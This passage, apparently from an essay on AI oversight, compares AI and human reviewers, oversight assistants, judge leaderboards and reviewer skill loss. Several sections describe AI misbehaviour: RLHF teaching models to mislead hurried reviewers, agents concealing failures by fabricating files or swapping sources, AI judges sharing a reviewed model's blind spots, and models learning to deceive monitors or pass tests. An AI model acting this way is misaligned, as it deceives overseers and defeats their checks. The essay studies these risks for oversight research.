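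An AI judge may simply favour AI text. To guard against this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company and had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, and they also kept it among reviews of similar length. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons when GPT-5.5 also received the manuscript.

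But rewriting changes only the style, and two AI models may still rate the same kinds of comment highly. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to the AI judge for this reason, and adds that the editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, notes that an AI also generated the categories for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The editors' judgements are the best evidence against AI favouritism, but they cover only ten pairs of reviews.

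A bigger limitation for oversight is that a review could be preferred even if it missed a paper's most serious flaw, because nobody had established which flaws the papers contained. Counting incorrect claims measures false alarms but not missed flaws. The rapidPeer reviewers were also told to help authors improve their drafts, not to decide whether a paper was fit to publish, whereas an overseer usually has to accept or reject the work. Li does concede that finding errors is a strength of AI, citing an experiment with errors planted in clinical trials.

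Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring accuracy in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
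|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer of each paper on the combined standard, although its criticisms were wrong nearly twice as often. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, which probably encouraged them to choose their strongest. The human reviewers had no limit, and the top-rated ones received 544 ratings that met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

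Authors have mixed opinions of AI reviews. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey preferred them on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found them long and poor at separating major problems from minor ones. Li cites another study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Still, the models in Kim and colleagues' study were close to the best human reviewers, and developers have released several stronger ones since, so there is now a strong case for replacing human reviewers with AI for comments on a draft.

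### Whether people still catch what the AI misses

A worse judge can still be useful if their errors differ from the AI's, and Shi and colleagues found that the errors do partly differ. In peer review, the difference is large. The three AI reviewers together missed about 41% of the human criticisms that met all three standards, though the five-criticism limit must account for some of that. The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, or lost track of content spread over long papers and supplementary files. They also made useful additions, as 26% of their criticisms had no human counterpart and about 82% of those were correct.

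An editor can pass on both sets of comments, but someone approving a database migration has to choose between "complete" and "incomplete". Two judges who disagree don't help with that choice unless somebody can tell which is right. The reply is therefore stronger when reviewers list specific problems that someone can check than when they only vote.

Human review stops helping once reviewers catch too few of the AI's errors to make up for the right answers they overturn. This could happen on one task years before it happens on another. Review can also fail because of how a company uses the AI. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may investigate the same areas and share its blind spots. Giving the assessment to only one of them may work better, because the other can still find what the AI missed.

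### People as the source of the standard

Many judgements depend on what people want. If the company in the migration example wanted to leave out closed accounts, a smaller new database would be correct, and an AI could not work that out from the row counts alone, however intelligent it was.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI on judgements of this kind. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers strongly preferred one over the other. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting answers about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But people have an advantage because their preferences define the right answer. An AI that judged research better than the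 researchers did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

Human preferences may also be an unreliable standard. In the comments on *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight*, a defender of human input suggested making it more reliable through deliberation, experts from diverse cultures, and AI help in countering bias. A critic replied that this was doomed as a main plan, partly because people aren't very consistent even in neutral conditions.

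People who set a standard don't necessarily need to check every output against it. Once the company has said that closed accounts don't matter, an AI can apply the rule to 10,000 records better than a person can. People still need to set the rule and settle cases it doesn't cover. Turner similarly argues that an accountable person should decide which papers a journal publishes, because that is a judgement about what a field should read.

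The reply fails altogether for plain questions of fact, such as whether 40 customers are missing. It also fails as a defence of quick human review if an AI predicts people's considered judgements better than a hurried reviewer does. A developer could test this by having several people discuss a sample of cases at length, then comparing their conclusions with the AI's verdicts and with ordinary five-minute reviews. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a similar statistical test, which uses a modest set of human-labelled examples to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. Any such test counts a mistake as correct if all the people make it.

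### A judge with the same faults

An AI judge may have the same weaknesses as the AI it checks. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs of human reviewers, even though the AI models came from three different companies. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found less diversity among AI reviewers than among human ones and called this a "hivemind effect".

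Adding more AI judges may therefore help less than it seems to. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, averaging the scores of *n* equally reliable judges is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

- Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends discounting the opinions of judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

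However, two reviewers may make the same criticism because both found the paper's biggest problem. Agreement on real flaws is harmless. The risk to oversight is that the judge will overlook flaws the first AI creates, and Gemini's poor record on Sonnet's errors in the study by Shi and colleagues is more direct evidence of this. If an AI deliberately hid a fault, a judge built from the same model might have the same reason to hide it.

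This reply would fail if a judge's misses overlapped with the AI's errors no more than people's misses do. Different training or different information, such as the results of queries the judge runs on both databases itself, could achieve that. A developer can measure the overlap for accidental errors, but measuring it for deliberate concealment is much harder because nobody has a reliable sample of successful concealment to test on.

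### Superhuman at oversight only

Transluce, the organisation behind Docent, agrees that people can't oversee advanced AI unaided, but wants AI to improve their understanding. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes "oversight assistants" that study other AI models and report back in terms people can act on. Someone could ask an assistant when a model deliberately underperforms, or whether the model has an aim it would deny.

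Transluce thinks such an assistant should be specialised, and better than any person at oversight tasks without being superhuman in general. An ordinary chatbot would reach that level only when AI as a whole did, which would be too late. Specialised training could get there sooner because many oversight tasks involve searching for something that is hard to find but easy to recognise. For example, finding a prompt that makes a model give harmful advice may take a huge number of attempts, but a second model can usually recognise the advice. The second model's ratings can then serve as the reward for training a better searcher.

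Transluce has also trained models to describe what makes a neuron in a neural network fire. To score a description, another model uses it to predict when the neuron will fire, and the researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity. One of these trained models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger. This suggests that a good oversight assistant needn't be as powerful as the AI it examines.

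Transluce would judge a complete assistant by whether its users can correctly answer probing questions about the AI. A reviewer of the migration might have to say what the script does with a date it can't read, and how many old customers have no new record. Someone who had only accepted a correct verdict of "incomplete" would fail. The test is demanding, but the examiner has to know the answers in advance. A reviewer could also answer every question correctly and still miss a problem nobody asked about.

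Readers of the proposal raised two further difficulties. Some faults are as hard to recognise as to find, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Transluce hopes to break these into simpler parts that people or models can check. A model might also learn to deceive the assistant if developers used the assistant's findings in training. Using the assistant only for audits would give the model less to learn from but make the assistant less useful. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Transluce nevertheless aims for a training objective as general for oversight as predicting the next word is for a language model's abilities.

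### Building better judges from people and AI

Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former DeepMind researchers, keeps people directly involved in judging AI behaviour. It started with an $11 million grant and plans to spend its first six months developing better judges, which are people, AIs or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI behaved correctly and as intended. Sampura will rank judges on a public leaderboard, improve the best ones, and later adapt them for training, evaluation and monitoring at AI developers. It expects that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks, and it sees trusted people as a layer of defence because their errors differ from the AI's.

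Commenters on the launch post doubted several parts of the plan. One asked how Sampura could build tests that expose the best models' weaknesses without a lot of human labour, and pointed out that reasonable people disagree about some of the proposed subjects, such as cultural bias and dependence on AI companions. Methods that transfer to ordinary tasks would also help developers make AI more capable, so the work might not favour safety in particular.

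Perhaps the most serious objection is that a fixed leaderboard can leave out something important, and researchers who keep improving their scores on it may make the omission worse. For example, a leaderboard based on average accuracy would have favoured the subtask assistant, even though Shi and colleagues' reviewers corrected fewer errors with it. Sampura also plans to work on the specifications that judges apply, but these can have gaps too.

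The programme also depends on people still having something to add. If AI became better at every part of a task, the best combination of people and AI would send nothing to people. A leaderboard that included AI-only judges would at least show when that happened.

### Reviewers who lose their skill

Where a reviewer most needs help can also change as the reviewer gains or loses skill. In the fact-checking experiments, practised raters no longer seemed to need the assistant's evidence. Reviewers can also lose skill and need more help when an assistant does work they used to practise.

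A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. If the AI caused the decline, it led doctors to find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies.

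The study was not randomised, so the AI may not be the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists a change in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and an existing trend as other explanations. The first seems especially plausible if doctors chose which patients to examine without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had not. Their study was also retrospective and covered only six doctors. AI may teach beginners what to look for and also make experts less watchful, but neither study is strong enough to establish this.

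For oversight, the loss would matter most when the assistant fails or when the reviewer has to catch its mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. The migration reviewers could check one job a week with the assistant switched off, which would also show whether they can still review without it.

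### Training that rewards whatever reviewers miss

The AI under review changes too, especially if its developer trains it on reviewers' approvals. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers that a model gave before and after such training. Nobody intended the training to make the model misleading, but afterwards people accepted more of its answers even though no more of them were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming tasks.

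This can happen even if the model doesn't become more persuasive. Suppose that, of 1,000 migrations, 100 lose records and 100 garble customers' names. Reviewers catch 80% of the migrations that lose records but only 20% of those that garble names. The developer trains the next model to reproduce the approved migrations in the same proportions, then repeats the process with that model's migrations.

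| Model | Faulty migrations per 1,000 | Share with garbled names | Faults that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 111 | 80% | 32% |
| Third | 78 | 94% | 24% |

As the models improve, reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining faults, even though the reviewers are as good as ever. This happens because training has mainly removed the faults they could see. If a tool helped them notice garbled names, training would remove those faults too, leaving the ones that both the tool and the reviewers miss.

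*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a more worrying version, in which tired reviewers approve confident summaries and simplified plans, and training then produces more such summaries and plans. The paper presents this loop as a risk but does not demonstrate it. However, researchers have found agents that conceal failures from users, for instance by fabricating files or replacing sources they couldn't open with others. An agent that could predict what a reviewer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

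The bottleneck can move without any training. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a tool that completely fixed the weakest stage of the review would leave four other stages that each stop only a small share of reviews. Fixing any one of them would achieve little, and further additions to the same tool would be wasted effort.

### Testing the assistant again

The results of testing an assistant therefore apply only to the reviewers, the assistant and the reviewed AI used in the test. A developer should repeat the test after replacing or retraining either AI, and after reviewers have used the assistant for some months. Each repeat needs the same kinds of faults as the first test, but in new examples so that reviewers can't remember them. It also needs faults collected from the current model by a method that doesn't rely on reviewers' approvals. Some reviewers should work with the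 assistant and some without it.

| Change since the last test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers catch fewer of the old kinds of fault | They have lost skill |
| Only assisted reviewers catch fewer of the old kinds | They defer more to the assistant, or it has got worse |
| Reviewers catch the old kinds as well as before, but miss more of the current model's faults | The errors have moved |
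| Unaided reviewers now do as well as assisted ones | They no longer need this help |

The developer should run an AI judge alone on the same cases, including sound ones, to learn whether the person still adds anything. If it does better than every arrangement that includes a person, the argument for replacing the person on that task becomes stronger.

Such tests take a lot of reviewer time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 60% to 45%, a developer needs about 170 reviewed faults per condition in each test. At five minutes each, that is 14 hours of work. If only one output in ten is faulty, so that reviewers face something like a normal queue, the work takes more than 140 hours.

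Between tests, a developer can watch for warning signs that are easier to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers spend less time per case while approving just as many, whether they overrule the agent less as its tasks get harder, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as growing experience, and the same data could be used to police employees. The signs are better used to decide when to run the next test early than to evaluate reviewers. The developer also has to keep the test faults, and reviewers' answers to them, out of the AI's training data, or the next model may learn to pass the test.
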